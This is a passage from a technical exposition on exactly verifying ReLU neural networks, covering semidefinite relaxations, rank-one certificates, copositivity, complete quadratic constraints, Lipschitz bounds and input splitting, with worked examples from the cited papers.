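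If H has rank one, then H = hhᵀ, where h contains the constant 1, a vector of inputs and a vector of neuron values. The constraints on H force each neuron value to be the ReLU of its weighted sum, so h describes an actual run of the network. The input in h is within ε of the original and changes the output by exactly L. The bound is therefore exact, and this input is a worst case.

The argument behind the test requires only constraints that together force z = max(0, x). The constraints in DeepSDP do so, although Ebihara and colleagues write that the test is not available with these earlier multipliers of Fazlyab and colleagues.

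They first tried the test on a random network with three inputs, six neurons and three outputs. For ε = 0.1 the bound was 0.1088, H had rank one, and the input from H also moved the output by 0.1088. Their second network, an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs and 500 neurons, was too large to solve directly. A neuron can change between active and inactive only if its weighted sum can reach zero within the ball of inputs. For an image of the digit 2 and ε = 0.1, this left only 26 neurons. The others were always zero or always linear within the ball, so removing them did not change the network's behaviour there.

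The solver took 2,289 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1416, again with a rank-one H. This bound also certified the classification. The right class scored 0.7448 and the next-highest class scored 0.5347. To close this gap of 0.2101, the output must move at least 0.2101/√2, or about 0.1485, which is more than the bound. The image has length 9.97, so the certificate covers changes of about 1 per cent of that length.

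The bound can still be exact when the rank is higher, because the solver may have mixed several exact solutions. We can take the input from the first column of H and run the network on it. For the neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, this gives x = 7/12 and an output of 7/12, so the maximum lies between 7/12 and the bound of 25/24. It is 1, so neither number is exact.

### Nonnegative variables

The relaxation becomes exact for every network, with any number of layers, if we also require its solution X to be completely positive. Suppose each input u lies between α and β, and let s = u − α and s′ = β − u. For each neuron, let p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). All these variables are nonnegative. Linear equations such as s + s′ = β − α and p − q = x, together with pq = 0 for each neuron, describe the network. We homogenise the equations with the extra variable τ and collect all the variables in a vector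 v. In the relaxation, X is already a sum of terms vvᵀ. Complete positivity also requires every v in the sum to have only nonnegative entries.

For each linear equation ℓ·v = 0, we require ℓᵀXℓ = 0. Since ℓᵀXℓ is the sum of the squares (ℓ·v)², every v satisfies the equation. The entry of X for pq is a sum of nonnegative products, so setting it to zero makes each product zero. So if τ > 0, v/τ is an actual run of the network. If τ = 0, then s and s′ must be zero, and working through the layers shows that every p and q is zero too. X is therefore a weighted average of actual runs, so its value cannot exceed the true maximum. This is a case of a theorem Samuel Burer published in 2009.

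The corresponding change in the S-procedure is to require the weighted sum to be only copositive in these variables, rather than positive semidefinite. Multipliers then exist for every bound above the true maximum. As with the complete set of constraints in the previous section, the hard part is now testing copositivity.

The usual substitute, a positive semidefinite matrix plus a matrix with nonnegative entries, amounts to adding the products of all pairs of nonnegative variables as constraints. Ebihara and colleagues use products of this kind, formed from 1, z and z − x. This version is still exact for one neuron with one input, which has just four variables: s, s′, p and q, since s + s′ determines τ. For the neuron with −4 ≤ x ≤ 1, multiplying 1 − x ≥ 0 by z ≥ 0 is enough to prove the exact bound:

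1 − z + z(z − x) − z(1 − x) = (1 − z)².

Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that multiplying z − x ≥ 0 by itself adds nothing, because the relaxation already implies the result. They conclude that such products only add computing time. This conclusion is right for squares, but the example shows that it is wrong for products of different quantities.

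### What a complete set of constraints adds

Vahedi Noori and colleagues' complete set contains every valid quadratic constraint on ReLU, but that alone does not make the bounds exact. They leave the study of any remaining error to future work.

For strict statements about quadratic forms, however, the construction behind Scherer's full-block multipliers shows that there is no loss. Treat all the neurons of a deep network as one long layer with inputs x and outputs z, and let N(x, z) = 0 be the linear equations that connect the actual layers. Suppose a form f is positive at every nonzero pair (x, z) that satisfies both these equations and ReLU. For a large enough number K,

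f(x, z) + K|N(x, z)|²

is then positive at every nonzero pair that satisfies ReLU, whether or not it satisfies the equations. This form therefore belongs to the complete set. It equals f wherever N(x, z) = 0, so it proves the statement.

The same argument works for differences between two runs, and it explains why the complete set lowered the Lipschitz bound of the three-neuron network in the previous section from 1.2528 to 1.1817. The network's largest gain over all combinations of slopes between 0 and 1 is 1.1817, reached when all three slopes equal 1. The usual constraints allow exactly the same slopes, so the S-procedure causes the entire gap between 1.2528 and 1.1817. In other networks, biases may prevent the neurons from reaching the worst combination of slopes, and then even the complete set for differences gives a Lipschitz bound that is too large.

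The cost grows quickly. For differences between runs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues need a copositivity condition for every pair of activation patterns, which makes 4ⁿ conditions on matrices of size 2n. The three-neuron network already has 64 conditions on 6 × 6 matrices, and the computing time rose from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. Their test for copositivity is not always exact at that size, though it caused no visible loss here. They suggest searching the complete set for smaller families that are cheaper to use. They found one such family, based on the inequality

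(Δx₁ − Δx₂)² + 2Δz₁Δz₂ ≥ 0,

but it did not improve the bound for this network.

Some other activation functions are much easier, such as MaxMin, which sorts two numbers into the larger and the smaller. MaxMin is linear on each of two half-planes, and a complete set of quadratic constraints needs only one positive semidefinite condition for each. A quadratic form has the same value at v and −v, so if it is nonnegative on a half-plane, it is nonnegative everywhere. But ReLU neurons divide the space into regions where each input has a fixed sign. With two or more neurons, such a region and its mirror image do not fill the space, which is why copositivity appears.

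### Splitting the problem

Dividing the input set can also remove the error. If we split −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 at zero, the bound on the output is 1/2 for the negative part and 1 for the positive part. The bound of 1/2 is too high, since the output there is zero, but the larger bound, 1, is the true maximum over the whole interval.

Ma and Sojoudi apply the same idea to combinations of the network's variables. Let x now contain all the inputs and neuron values, and let X be the matrix that replaces xxᵀ. The relaxation allows φᵀXφ to be larger than (φᵀx)² for any vector φ. If s = φᵀx lies between l and u, then s² ≤ (l + u)s − lu, because a parabola lies below its chord. We can therefore require

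φᵀXφ ≤ (l + u)s − lu.

The chord is at most (u − l)²/4 above the parabola. Dividing the interval into k equal parts, each with its own chord, reduces this maximum gap by a factor of k². When φ selects a single input, the chord condition is the input limit for a smaller interval, so the method includes ordinary input splitting.

The requirement that one of several chord conditions hold is not convex, so a semidefinite solver cannot use it directly. Ma and Sojoudi solve a linear program to look for an inequality that holds in every case but not at the current solution. They add it to the relaxation, solve again and repeat. For φ they choose directions in which X and xxᵀ differ most. They find l and u by solving further semidefinite programs, and they report that the gap shrinks as they add inequalities.

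Other exact methods don't use semidefinite programming. *LipBaB* (2021) repeatedly divides the input space and bounds the Lipschitz constant on each part. It can stop early with an approximation or continue to the exact value. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming for networks with one output, and also proves that even approximating the constant is hard in the worst case.
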